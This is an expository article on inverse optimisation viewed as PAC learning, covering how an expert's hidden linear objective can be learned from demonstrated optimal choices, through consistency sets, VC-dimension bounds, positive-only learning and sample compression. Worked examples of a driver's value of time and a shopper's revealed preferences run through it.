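# Learning an expert's hidden objective from its optimal choices: inverse optimisation as PAC learning

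## The setting: choices that reveal only that an action was best

Inverse optimisation is the problem of inferring a person's objective from their decisions. We are given the options and the person's choice, and we look for an objective under which that choice was best, whereas in ordinary optimisation we are given the objective and look for the best option. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a survey of the field, describes uses in transport, health care and power systems, where an analyst has records of the routes people took or the treatments doctors prescribed and wants to infer the preferences behind them.

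Usually the analyst also wants to predict the expert's future choices, and hopes that an objective that explains the recorded choices will explain later ones too. Learning theory addresses whether this hope is justified and how many recorded choices are needed.

### Where the problem came from

In mathematical programming, work on the problem began with road traffic. *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem* (Burton and Toint, 1992) starts from traffic models, which assume that drivers take the cheapest route to their destination. Planners estimate what each stretch of road costs a driver in time, distance or money, but drivers often perceive different costs. Planners can observe some of the routes people drive, so Burton and Toint adjust the estimates as little as possible, in the least-squares sense, to make every observed route a cheapest one. Their other main application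 is in seismology, where no one chooses the path. Seismic waves reach a recording station by the fastest path through the rock, and geologists use the arrival times to reconstruct how long the waves take to cross each patch of ground.

In *Inverse Optimization*, Ahuja and Orlin (2001) stated the problem in general form. Given an optimisation problem, a prior cost vector c and a feasible solution, the inverse problem is to find the cost vector closest to c under which that solution is optimal. They proved that the inverse of a linear program (a linear objective under linear constraints) is also a linear program when distance from c is measured by either the total change across all costs or the largest change in any one cost.

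Both papers use a prior guess to choose among the many suitable objectives, and they count the result as a success if it makes the observed solution optimal. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures success on new cases, and most of the definitions below follow that paper.

Artificial intelligence researchers reached a similar problem through reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts over many time steps, each action affects the situation that follows, and the agent tries to collect as much total reward as it can. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy, meaning its rule for acting, or from its observed behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement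 learning* (2000), with two algorithms for a learner who knows the whole policy and a third for one who has only a finite set of observed trajectories. They already treated the fact that many rewards fit the same behaviour as a central difficulty. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted combination of known features. Their example is driving, where it is hard to write down how the various desiderata trade off.

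The theory of single choices makes the same assumption about features but has no time steps. Someone choosing among three routes compares them once. An agent acting over time must also consider how each action affects its later options, so we start with the simpler case of single choices.

### An expert, a score and a record of choices

An expert faces a *context* s, which includes a list of available actions. Each action a has d measurable attributes, called *features*, which form a vector ψ(s,a). The expert attaches a weight to each feature, and θ* is the vector of these weights. An action's score is the weighted sum ⟨θ*, ψ(s,a)⟩, and the expert takes the action with the highest score. For any weight vector θ, the *greedy actions* in a context are the available actions that maximise ⟨θ, ψ(s,a)⟩.

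The learner is assumed to know the features and the available actions but not θ*. This assumption matters because a planner who does not know that a road was closed will misread why a driver avoided it. The objective has to be linear only in the weights, so it can be nonlinear in the variables. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani show in *Learning in Inverse Optimization* that a quadratic cost has this form when products of the variables are used as features. The modeller still has to choose the features.

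A *demonstration* is a pair (s, a*), where s is a context and a* is the action the expert chose in it. The learner has T demonstrations. Fatemi and colleagues assume that the expert's best action is always unique, so the expert never has to break a tie.

Now for what a demonstration establishes. The expert preferred a* to everything else on offer, so no alternative scores higher under θ*. A candidate θ is compatible with the demonstration if the same holds under θ, that is, if

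⟨θ, ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a*)⟩ ≤ 0 for every available action a.

With K actions in the context, this gives K − 1 nontrivial inequalities (the one for a* is 0 ≤ 0). The set of all θ that satisfy the inequalities from all T demonstrations is the *consistency set*. Any rule that always returns a member of this set is a *sample-consistent estimator*. There are many such rules, since the definition allows the rule to return any member.

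### A driver and three routes

Suppose a driver values a minute at v dollars and wants to minimise the toll plus the dollar value of the travel time. One morning there are three routes: 30 minutes with no toll, 20 minutes for $4, and 15 minutes for $9. The driver takes the second.

If a minute is worth v dollars to the driver, a route of m minutes and c dollars costs the driver vm + c. Since the second route was at least as good as the first, 20v + 4 ≤ 30v, which gives v ≥ 0.4. Since it was at least as good as the third, 20v + 4 ≤ 15v + 9, which gives v ≤ 1. This one choice therefore shows that a minute is worth between 40 cents and a dollar to this driver.

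On another day the driver takes a free 25-minute route over a 15-minute route that costs $6, so 25v ≤ 15v + 6, or v ≤ 0.6. Together the two demonstrations leave 0.4 ≤ v ≤ 0.6. A learner who always reports the midpoint of this interval, here 50 cents a minute, is using a sample-consistent estimator, and so is one who always reports the lower end.

The cost of each of the first morning's routes, at four values of v that the first choice allows, looks like this.

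| Route | v = 0.4 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.6 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min, free | $12.00 | $15.00 | $18.00 | $30.00 |
| 20 min, $4 | $12.00 | $14.00 | $16.00 | $24.00 |
| 15 min, $9 | $15.00 | $16.50 | $18.00 | $24.00 |

At 0.4 and 1, the endpoints of the first interval, the chosen route ties with a rejected one. The inequalities allow ties, so the consistency set includes both endpoints, even though neither can be the true value for a driver with a unique best route.

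Some further choices would teach the learner nothing. If the driver next refuses to pay $20 to save ten minutes, that shows only that v ≤ 2, which the learner already knew. With two routes on offer, a choice narrows the interval only if the price per minute saved lies strictly between 40 and 60 cents. Those are also the only prices at which the best route differs between two values inside the interval. So the trips on which the learner might still go wrong are the same trips on which seeing the driver's choice would narrow the interval. Much of the optimism about learning from demonstrations comes from this coincidence.

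### The cone, and the scale that nobody observes

The driver example fixed the weight on a dollar at 1. Without that convention the driver has two weights, θ₁ for a minute and θ₂ for a dollar, with features ψ = (−m, −c), because minutes and dollars both count against a route. The first morning's inequalities become

−10θ₁ + 4θ₂ ≤ 0 and 5θ₁ − 5θ₂ ≤ 0,

and the second day adds 10θ₁ − 6θ₂ ≤ 0. Each of these picks out the points on one side of a straight line through the origin. Their intersection is a wedge with its tip at the origin, containing the weights with 0.4θ₂ ≤ θ₁ ≤ 0.6θ₂. Adding demonstrations can make the wedge thinner but can never move its tip.

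The same happens in any dimension. If two weight vectors satisfy a set of inequalities of this form, so does any weighted average of them, so the consistency set is convex. If θ satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of θ, so the set is also a cone. Burton and Toint already described their feasible road costs as an intersection of half-spaces. They also noted that the number of competing paths between two places can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so listing every inequality can be impractical. Their algorithm instead looks for violated inequalities as it runs, by computing shortest paths under the current costs.

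Because the objectives consistent with the expert's choices form a cone, those choices cannot reveal the scale of θ*. A driver with weights (0.5, 1) and a driver with weights (50, 100) choose alike on every trip, so a record of their choices could not show whether the second cares a hundred times as much about travel. The usual remedy is to fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting one weight to 1, as in the driver example, or by requiring θ to have length 1. These conventions also exclude the all-zero objective, which satisfies every inequality and makes every action greedy. Rescaling leaves the greedy actions unchanged, so fixing the scale does not affect prediction, but the learner can recover at most the direction of θ*.

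### What the learner never sees

The expert's choices are all the learner gets. It is easy to underestimate how little that is.

The learner does not see scores. After both trips, it knows only that taking the 20-minute route on the first morning left the driver better off by somewhere between $0 (at v = 0.4) and $2 (at v = 0.6). The demonstration is the same whether the chosen route was slightly better or much better. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that the learner therefore can't use the obvious statistical approach of fitting a regression to the expert's cost values, because the data don't contain them.

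The learner also doesn't see how the expert ranks the rejected actions. The first morning's choice doesn't reveal whether the driver's second-best route was the slow free one or the fast expensive one, and the table shows that the answer changes at v = 0.6. The second demonstration shows that v ≤ 0.6, so the free route was at least as good as the fast one. The learner can therefore sometimes deduce a ranking, but only from what the choices reveal about the weights.

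Finally, a learner who acts and is then shown the expert's choice does not find out how bad a mistake was. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, give the example of a medical resident who proposes a treatment for each patient and then learns which one the attending physician chose. If the two differ, the resident does not learn whether the proposal was nearly as good or dangerously worse by the attending's criterion.

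### Three measures of error

Suppose the learner has settled on an estimate of the expert's objective and then sees a new context. We can define failure in more than one way, and the definition affects how useful a theorem is.

*Set-level mismatch* is the probability, on a fresh context, that the expert's action is not among the greedy actions of the learned objective. *Action-level mismatch* is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's. If the learner takes greedy actions, action-level mismatch is at least as large as set-level mismatch, and any difference is due to ties. For the learner who reports v = 0.4, the 30-minute and 20-minute routes tie at $12 if the first morning's routes come up again. The driver's choice is among the greedy actions, so this does not count as a set-level mismatch. But if the learner breaks ties in favour of free roads, it takes the wrong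 route every time.

*Regret* measures how much worse the learner's action is by the expert's own objective:

⟨θ*, ψ(s,a*) − ψ(s,a)⟩,

where a is the action the learner took. Over a sequence of choices, regrets add up. Suppose the driver's true value is 45 cents a minute and the learner believes 55. Offered 40 minutes free or 30 minutes for $5, the driver takes the free route, at a cost of $18. The learner pays the toll, which by the driver's lights costs $18.50. That is one mismatch and a regret of 50 cents. Multiply all the times and tolls by ten and it is still one mismatch, but the regret is $5.

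A low mismatch probability does not by itself guarantee low regret, because a rare mistake can cause arbitrarily large regret if the features are unbounded. Fatemi and colleagues therefore assume bounded features in order to bound regret using the mismatch probability. Regret also depends on the scale of θ*, since doubling θ* doubles every regret without changing any choice. A bound on regret is therefore meaningful only relative to a fixed scale, which Gupta and colleagues set by taking both the expert's weights and the actions from a ball of radius 1.

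### What a PAC guarantee promises

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Valiant (1984) introduced the idea, and *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the standard modern treatment. Contexts arrive independently from a fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know. A *PAC guarantee* means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample of demonstrations, the error on fresh cases is at most ε. The number of demonstrations needed may depend on ε and δ, but the same number must suffice for every distribution.

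We need δ because the sample might by bad luck consist of T near-copies of the same trip, and ε because even a representative sample leaves some contexts unsettled.

The basic version of the model also assumes that the problem is *realizable*, meaning that some objective in the class explains the expert's choices without error. In the example, this means that the driver cares only about minutes and dollars and never makes a mistake. If the driver later paid $7 to save ten minutes, the learner would need both v ≥ 0.7 and v ≤ 0.6, which is impossible. Either the driver made a mistake or the model lacks a feature, such as a dislike of a certain bridge. Chan and colleagues classify the literature by how it treats this situation. Classical inverse optimisation requires a perfect fit, while data-driven inverse optimisation allows some misfit but penalises it. The realizable setting combines the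 classical requirement of a perfect fit with a large random sample.

For the driver it is possible to derive a PAC guarantee by hand. Suppose every trip offers a free route and a faster toll route, and let x be the price per minute saved. The driver pays when x is at most v* and refuses when x is above it. Suppose also that x has a continuous distribution. A learner with a consistent estimate v̂ errs on a fresh trip only if x falls between v̂ and v*. Now mark off a band of prices just below v* that has probability ε, and another just above it. If at least one demonstration falls in each band, then v̂ is trapped close enough to v* that the error is at most ε. (If there is less than ε of probability on one side, an estimate on that side cannot err by more than ε anyway.) The chance that all T demonstrations miss a given band is (1 − ε)^T, which is at most e^(−εT). There are two bands, so the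 guarantee holds once 2e^(−εT) ≤ δ, that is, once

T ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε.

Seventy-four trips are enough for an error of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution and however the learner picks v̂ from the interval.

The argument so far uses the fact that prices lie on a line, with the driver's threshold somewhere along it. For richer classes of rules, learning theorists need a measure of how flexible the class is. The most common is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For a class of yes/no rules, it is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) works it out for thresholds on a line, which is the driver's case. If there is a single toll offer at 50 cents per minute saved, the driver accepts it for some values of v and refuses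 it for others, so the class can label one case both ways. If there are two offers, at 20 cents and at 50 cents, the driver may accept both, refuse both, or accept only the cheaper, but no value of v makes the driver accept only the more expensive one. The same is true of any other pair of prices, so the VC dimension is 1.

A finite VC dimension limits how many patterns of behaviour the learner has to tell apart. Twenty toll offers at different prices admit 2²⁰ conceivable patterns of acceptance and refusal, or just over a million, but thresholds can produce only 21 of them. Sutherland proves that once the number of cases exceeds the VC dimension, the number of achievable patterns grows only polynomially in the number of cases, with the VC dimension as the exponent. In d dimensions, the rules that check which side of a hyperplane through the origin a point lies on have VC dimension exactly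 d. Each inequality in the consistency set is a check of this kind, which suggests that this result might apply. But a demonstration with K actions involves K − 1 such checks at once, and it supplies only cases where the right answer is "yes, this action was best".

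## The view that any objective fitting the sample will predict well

The most optimistic view of inverse optimisation is that, given enough demonstrations, every objective that explains the observed choices will also predict the next one, or at least not contradict it. It would then hardly matter which objective in the consistency set the learner reports. The argument for this view treats inverse optimisation as yes/no classification, where the VC dimension already bounds how many examples are enough. Fatemi and colleagues set out this translation but prefer a different argument.

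### From objectives to yes/no rules

For each weight vector θ, define a rule that takes a context and an action and returns 1 or 0:

h_θ(s,a) = 1 if a is greedy under θ in context s, and 0 otherwise.

We say that θ accepts the action in the first case and rejects it in the second. On the driver's first morning, the rule for 50 cents a minute accepts the 20-minute route and rejects the other two. The training examples are the demonstrations (s, a*), and each has label 1 because the expert's action is greedy under θ*.

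The rule for θ errs on a fresh example exactly when it rejects the expert's action, meaning that the action is not greedy under θ. Its error probability is therefore the set-level mismatch. The rule for the expert's own θ* never rejects the expert's action, so its error is zero and the problem is realizable. The consistency set contains every θ under which all T demonstrated actions are greedy, so θ belongs to it exactly when its rule makes no errors on the demonstrations.

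Let D be the VC dimension of the class of all rules h_θ. If D is finite and T is at least D, the textbook theorem for realizable problems applies directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ in the consistency set has a set-level mismatch of at most the order of

(D log(T/D) + log(1/δ)) / T.

Apart from the logarithm, then, twice as many demonstrations halve the bound.

### Why the bound holds

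A single bad objective, one whose mismatch exceeds ε, fits all T demonstrations with probability at most (1 − ε)^T, which is tiny once T is well above 1/ε. If there were only a thousand candidate objectives, multiplying this by a thousand would bound the probability that any bad one fits. But there are infinitely many, and with enough candidates some bad one might fit by luck.

Many weight vectors behave identically on any finite list of contexts, so we want to count patterns of behaviour instead of vectors. But an objective's mismatch also depends on contexts outside the list. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by introducing an imaginary second sample.

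Suppose some θ in the consistency set has mismatch above ε. Draw T more demonstrations, which the learner never sees. On average θ errs on more than εT of them, and by Chebyshev's inequality it errs on at least εT/2 of them with probability at least one half, as long as T ≥ 8/ε. So the probability that the consistency set contains such a θ is at most twice the probability that some θ makes no errors on the first sample and at least εT/2 errors on the second.

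That event concerns only 2T demonstrations. Since they are independent draws from the same distribution, we can pool them and split them at random into two halves of size T. Suppose a given θ errs on k of the pooled demonstrations. For the event to occur with this θ, all k errors must land in the second half. The chance of this is at most 2^(−k), because each error has at most an even chance of landing there given that the earlier ones did. When k is at least εT/2, the chance is at most 2^(−εT/2).

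Now we can count. On the pool, θ matters only through its pattern of errors, and the polynomial limit on achievable patterns, known as Sauer's lemma, allows at most (2eT/D)^D of them. Adding up the chances over all patterns gives

P(some θ in the consistency set has mismatch above ε) ≤ 2 · (2eT/D)^D · 2^(−εT/2).

The number of patterns grows polynomially in T while the last factor shrinks exponentially. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

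ε = (2/T) · (D log₂(2eT/D) + log₂(2/δ)),

which is the bound above with its constants filled in. (For δ up to one half, this ε also meets the condition T ≥ 8/ε.)

### How large D is when there are K actions

None of this helps until we know that D is finite, which we can show by counting.

Take n pairs, each a context with one of its actions. Whether θ accepts a given pair depends on K − 1 inequalities, one for each rival action, so the labels of all n pairs depend on n(K − 1) inequalities. Each of these checks on which side of a hyperplane through the origin some vector lies, and such checks have VC dimension d. As θ varies, the inequalities can therefore come out true or false in at most (e·n(K − 1)/d)^d different ways, and the n pairs can't receive more labellings than that. To label n pairs in every possible way, the class needs 2^n labellings. So D can be no larger than the largest n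 for which

2^n ≤ (e·n(K − 1)/d)^d.

Take logarithms to base 2 and divide by d:

n/d ≤ log₂(e(K − 1)) + log₂(n/d).

When n/d is at least 4, the last term is at most half of n/d, so n ≤ 2d log₂(e(K − 1)). D is therefore at most of order d log K. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles this limit, while doubling the number of actions adds only about 2d.

Fatemi and colleagues ran simulations with 15 actions, and in one of them the expert had 10 features. For d = 10 and K = 15, the inequality holds at n = 83 but fails at n = 84, so D is at most 83. This bound is loose. With only two actions, the same inequality holds at n = 30, even though the rule then checks a single hyperplane and has a VC dimension of at most 10.

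We can recover some of the loss by leaving D out altogether. The two-sample argument needs only the number of patterns on 2T pairs, and we have just bounded that number by (2eT(K − 1)/d)^d. Putting this into the proof gives

ε = (2/T) · (d log₂(2eT(K − 1)/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

Here d multiplies the logarithm and K appears only inside it. Both versions need a finite K. When the expert chooses from infinitely many actions, the count gives no limit, and D can be infinite.

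Fatemi and colleagues also object to D on principle. D measures how freely the class can label arbitrary pairs of contexts and actions, but the data only ever pair a context with the expert's own action. Jha and Zick (2019), in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts*, define a dimension that partly meets this objection. They study how to learn solutions to games from samples, such as a division of players into groups that no set of players would rather leave. Their dimension is the largest number of cases on which the candidate solutions can fail in every possible combination, with the true game held fixed. They prove that any solution with no failures on the sample obeys a bound of the usual form, with this dimension in place of D.

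For inverse optimisation, the true game corresponds to θ*, a candidate solution to θ, and a failure to a rejected expert action. The resulting dimension can't exceed D, since it involves fewer pairs. In Jha and Zick's setting, two games can produce the same sample even though different solutions fit it under each game, so a learner may be unable to tell whether a solution is consistent. This difficulty doesn't arise in inverse optimisation, because whether θ fits a demonstration depends only on the expert's action, which the learner sees.

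### A guarantee for every consistent rule at once

The bound holds for all objectives in the consistency set simultaneously. The learner can therefore study the sample before choosing whether to report the midpoint of the driver's interval or its lower end. Even an adversary who knew θ* and picked the worst objective in the set could not push the set-level mismatch above the bound, except in a fraction δ of samples. Fatemi and colleagues' own theorems require the estimator to be the unique solution of some optimisation problem, but this bound does not.

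This generality is useful in practice. Fatemi and colleagues propose a search for a consistent objective that takes little computation. It starts from some nonzero weights, finds the inequality that they violate most, shifts them just far enough to satisfy it, and repeats. After finitely many steps the weights may still lie outside the consistency set, so the theorems in the paper do not cover them. But a learner can check the T(K − 1) inequalities directly, and if they all hold, the VC bound applies however the learner found the weights.

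In simulations, Fatemi and colleagues trained this method and two exact ones on up to 300 demonstrations and tested them on 1,000 fresh contexts, averaging over ten runs. For all three methods, the share of wrong actions fell roughly in proportion to 1/T and was larger when the expert had more features. This method, which needs little computation, did about as well as one of the exact ones. We would expect these results if the optimistic view were right, but they are fairly weak evidence for it, because testing three sensible methods on random data reveals little about the worst objective in the consistency set. The contexts were also random matrices with continuous entries, so the ties between actions that cause the problem almost never occurred on fresh contexts.

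### The objective that accepts everything

Every training example has the label 1. What happens if the learner reports θ = 0?

The all-zero objective makes every action greedy, so its hypothesis h_0 always returns 1. It makes no errors on the demonstrations, its set-level mismatch on fresh contexts is zero, and the VC bound holds for it. But a learner using this objective cannot tell which route the driver will take.

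The proof is sound, but every case that can occur has the answer "yes", so a rule that always answers "yes" is perfect. The usual lower bound on sample size fails for the same reason. Jha and Zick recall that when both labels are present, any learner needs at least on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Here a learner who reports θ = 0 achieves zero set-level mismatch without seeing any demonstrations.

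So what does the bound leave uncontrolled? Suppose that θ accepts some action that the expert would not take. Either θ rejects the expert's action, or it accepts both and they tie. These cases exclude each other, so

P(θ accepts a wrong action) = set-level mismatch + P(the expert's action ties for best under θ).

The VC bound limits the first term on the right and has no bearing on the second, which for θ = 0 equals 1.

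The obvious repair is to forbid θ = 0, which any convention that fixes the scale does. Fatemi and colleagues require the set of allowed parameters to contain at most one point from each ray out of the origin. Zero can't belong to such a set, because every multiple of zero is zero. In their simulations, they require the weights to sum to 1.

Their version also needs the allowed set to be closed and convex. A closed convex set that excludes the origin lies on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, so the modeller must know in advance which half of the space of weights contains θ*. This is harmless for the driver, because setting the weight on a dollar to 1 assumes only that the driver dislikes paying tolls. It is less obviously harmless with dozens of features whose weights have unknown signs. The VC argument doesn't use convexity, so it lets the learner require θ to have length 1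 and assume nothing about signs.

Excluding the origin removes only one point, and other objectives have the same defect. Suppose the modeller adds the number of passengers in the car, which is the same on every route, to the driver's features. An objective that puts all its weight on passengers has length 1, and its weights sum to 1, but it makes every route greedy on every trip. It passes the test even though it distinguishes between routes no better than the zero vector does.

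A careful modeller would drop that feature. Fatemi and colleagues give an example where the problem is harder to spot. There are two equally likely contexts, s = 0 and s = 1. An action is a point (a₁, a₂) in the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The features are a₁, a₂ and s·a₂, and the expert's weights are (1, −1, 2). The expert's score is therefore a₁ − a₂ in context 0, where the expert chooses (1, −1), and a₁ + a₂ in context 1, where the expert chooses (1, 1).

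The weights (1, 0, 0) score an action by a₁ alone. Both of the expert's actions have a₁ = 1, the highest value available, so both are optimal under this objective. It is therefore consistent with every possible sample, and its set-level mismatch is zero. But every other action with a₁ = 1 is also optimal under it, and it puts no weight on a₂, the only part of the expert's choice that differs between the two contexts. If only the four corners of the square are available, a learner that breaks ties by tossing a coin takes the wrong action half the time, however many demonstrations it has seen.

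### Learning from positive examples alone

Learning theorists have studied data with only "yes" labels since the field began. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes the general counterpart of θ = 0, which is the rule that always answers "yes". If a class contains this rule, the rule fits every positive sample and errs on every point outside the target.

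Most accounts trace PAC learning to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), but Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that his model differs from the one textbooks now teach. Valiant's learner receives random positive examples but no random negative ones, and may ask an oracle whether a particular case is positive. The rule it outputs must never answer "yes" wrongly, but may miss a small share of the positive cases. The VC bound for inverse optimisation, by contrast, does not limit wrong "yes" answers.

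A learner can meet this demand by starting out too strict. Suppose the concept is a list of requirements, such as having a trunk and having four legs. The learner starts with every requirement it can express and removes each one that some positive example fails to meet. It never removes a true requirement, so its list is never more permissive than the true one. The all-zero objective is the opposite extreme, with no requirements.

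Natarajan (1987) and Shvaytser (1990, *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*) asked what a learner can do without the oracle. In the general form of the strict strategy, the learner accepts a case only if every rule that fits the sample accepts it. These cases form the *closure* of the sample. The true rule fits the sample, so it accepts every case in the closure, and the learner never wrongly accepts a case.

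The driver's two demonstrations left v between 40 and 60 cents. If a toll road costs 30 cents per minute saved, paying is optimal for every remaining value of v, so a learner that uses the closure accepts the toll road. If it costs 50 cents, paying is optimal for some values and refusing for others, so the learner accepts neither route. That may suit a system that can ask for help, but someone who has to drive to work must take one of the roads. No value of v rules out both routes, so the closure does not correspond to any objective.

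How much this strictness limits learning depends on the class. According to Hanneke and colleagues' summary of the classical results, positive examples suffice exactly when the class still has finite VC dimension after we add every intersection of its rules. Half-spaces in two or more dimensions do not meet this condition, because intersecting them produces polygons with any number of sides. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) extends the impossibility result to distributions with a guaranteed minimum share of positive cases, so the rarity of positive cases does not explain it.

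Natarajan also considered learners who must report a member of the original class, as someone looking for an objective must. If such a learner may never wrongly answer "yes", the class has to contain the closure of every sample. Natarajan conjectured that the same condition is necessary even when a few wrong acceptances are allowed. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) disproved the conjecture and found the correct condition. The paper divides the error much as we did above. A finite VC dimension limits wrong rejections for every rule that fits the sample, but limiting wrong acceptances requires a separate condition.

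That condition, which they call uniform exterior separability, requires a list of consistent rules of which only a small fraction accept any given case outside the closure. The length of the list may depend on that fraction but not on the sample. A learner who draws a rule at random from the list will rarely accept any particular wrong case. One of their examples uses the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every i from 3 upwards. A learner who has seen only 1s and 2s, many of each, can't report {1, 2} because that set is not in the class. It instead reports {1, 2, i} with i drawn at random from a long range, so it is unlikely to include any particular wrong number.

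Ben-David and colleagues also construct a class that some deterministic learner can learn from positive examples, but that no deterministic learner can learn while always reporting a rule that fits the sample. As a general principle about positive-only data, then, the optimistic view is false. The later paper by Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra goes further. For one class of VC dimension 2, the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether a deterministic learner that reports members of the class exists. (On countable domains they do settle such questions, by means of combinatorial conditions.)

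I think inverse optimisation escapes most of this, because of where its negative cases are.

In general positive-only learning, negative examples can lie anywhere and the learner never sees one, but in inverse optimisation they are the other actions on the list the expert chose from, so the learner sees them all. If the expert's best action is always unique, the correct label for every other action is "no". The definition of the consistency set discards this information when it allows ties, but ties are the only wrong acceptances that the VC bound doesn't already limit, because any other wrong acceptance is also a wrong rejection of the expert's action.

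Choosing the objective at random also avoids ties. Fatemi and colleagues observe that when the action lists are finite and the expert's best action is unique, the consistency set contains a small ball around θ*. If the learner draws θ from a continuous distribution over the consistency set, the expert's action ties with a particular rival in a given context with probability zero, because the weights that produce such a tie lie on a hyperplane. Action-level mismatch then equals set-level mismatch, and the VC bound covers both. So the optimistic view holds for almost every objective that fits the sample. The exceptions still matter in practice because optimisation software often returns a point on the boundary of the feasible set, where the expert's action ties with others. An estimator that requires a margin for the expert's action avoids these exceptions without randomness.

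Valiant's paper also contains a counting argument that doesn't involve labellings. Suppose an urn holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. Valiant proved that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to bring the unseen types below a fraction 1/h of the urn. Until then, each draw has at least a 1/h chance of revealing a new type, and this can happen only S times. A demonstration resembles a draw because it either shrinks the consistency set or is evidence that few contexts still would. The analogy is incomplete, because demonstrations can keep shrinking the set indefinitely and S has no obvious counterpart. But if we replace S with the number of parameters d and set both ε and δ to 1/h, Valiant's formula becomes the sample size that Fatemi and colleagues prove sufficient for their estimators, with no logarithm multiplying d.

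## The view that the number of unknown parameters is what counts

If an expert's objective has ten unknown weights, the learner has to find ten numbers, whether each choice is between two actions or two thousand. This suggests that the number of demonstrations needed should depend on the number of weights, d, and not on the number of actions, K. The VC argument doesn't quite show this, because its bound grows with log K and multiplies d by a logarithm of the sample size. Later arguments remove both logarithms, and the first came from the study of shoppers.

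### What purchases reveal

A shopper with a fixed budget buys the bundle of goods she likes best among those she can afford at today's prices. Since Samuelson's work in the 1930s, economists have studied how to infer her tastes from such purchases, a field called *revealed preference*. Their classic result is Afriat's theorem. If some utility function that increases with every good explains a finite record of purchases, then a concave, piecewise linear one explains it too.

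Explaining a record is easier than predicting the next purchase, as Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, stress. Afriat's method produces a utility function whose description is about as long as the record itself, so it tends to overfit. Beigman and Vohra (2006) had already shown how serious this is. They proved that the class of all monotone, concave utilities has infinite fat-shattering dimension, which is the counterpart of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values. No learner can therefore promise useful predictions for every distribution of prices, however many purchases it sees. (They also found an exception. If the utilities satisfy a condition that limits jumps, the dimension is finite and learning is possible.)

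Zadimoghaddam and Roth responded by restricting the class. They assumed that a unit of good i is always worth the same amount vᵢ to the shopper, that she can buy any fraction of a unit, and that she wants at most one unit of each good. Such a shopper ranks the goods by value per dollar and buys in that order until her money runs out. If she buys a full unit of coffee at $4 and no tea at $3, then a unit of coffee is worth at least 4/3 as much to her as a unit of tea. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the ratio vᵢ/vⱼ for every pair of goods, and predicts using any values that satisfy all the bounds.

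Their proof applies the two-band argument for the driver's value of time to each pair of goods, with price ratios in place of prices per minute. Since a mistake about any pair can make the prediction wrong, each pair is allowed an error of only about ε/d², where d is the number of goods. The sample size is therefore of order (d²/ε) ln(d²/δ). They use a single accuracy parameter for both ε and δ. For ten goods, with both set to 5 per cent, that expression comes to about 15,000 purchases.

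This seems too many. Ten goods form 45 pairs, but the 45 ratios contain only nine free numbers, because the coffee–tea and tea–sugar ratios together fix the coffee–sugar ratio. A proof that treats each pair as a separate problem counts the same information several times. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) removed the extra factor of d by showing that d/ε purchases suffice, up to a logarithmic factor. This settled a question that Zadimoghaddam and Roth had left open.

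### Keeping d examples and discarding the rest

Balcan and colleagues treat the shopper as an expert with a linear score. The features of a bundle are the amounts of each good in it, and the weights are the values per unit. For given prices and a given budget, it is enough to compare bundles that use up the budget and contain at most one fractional amount, and there are finitely many of these. The learner then solves the following problem, a version of the *support vector machine* for choices among several options:

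minimise ‖θ‖ subject to ⟨θ, ψ(s,a*) − ψ(s,a)⟩ ≥ 1 for every rejected action a in every demonstration.

The learner takes the shortest weight vector under which the expert's action scores at least 1 higher than each alternative. Balcan and colleagues proved that this vector points in the same direction as the output of an earlier algorithm by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), which returns the point nearest to the origin in the convex hull of all the difference vectors ψ(s,a*) − ψ(s,a).

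The geometry of this nearest point, w, explains why d matters. The whole hull lies on or beyond the hyperplane that passes through w at right angles to the vector w, so w must be an average of difference vectors on that hyperplane. Because the hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, Carathéodory's theorem implies that w is an average of at most d of these vectors, which come from at most d demonstrations. If the learner discards the other demonstrations and reruns the algorithm, it gets the same w.

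An algorithm with this property is a *sample compression scheme*. To see why compression helps prediction, choose d of the T demonstrations without looking at the others, and compute the objective that they determine. The remaining T − d demonstrations had no influence on this objective, so they are a fair test of it. If its error exceeds ε, it passes the test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(T−d). The learner does look at all the data before settling on its d demonstrations, so we have to allow for every possible choice. Writing C(T,d) for the number of ways to choose d items out of T, this gives

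P(error above ε) ≤ C(T,d) · (1 − ε)^(T−d).

Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, state this bound for compression schemes in general, and it does not involve K. The logarithm remains in the sample size because C(T,d) can be nearly as large as (eT/d)^d, so the sample size in Balcan and colleagues' theorem is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

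The same method covers indivisible goods and prices that change with the quantity bought. It also covers utilities in which each good's value per unit falls in up to κ steps of known length; learning these takes about κd/ε purchases.

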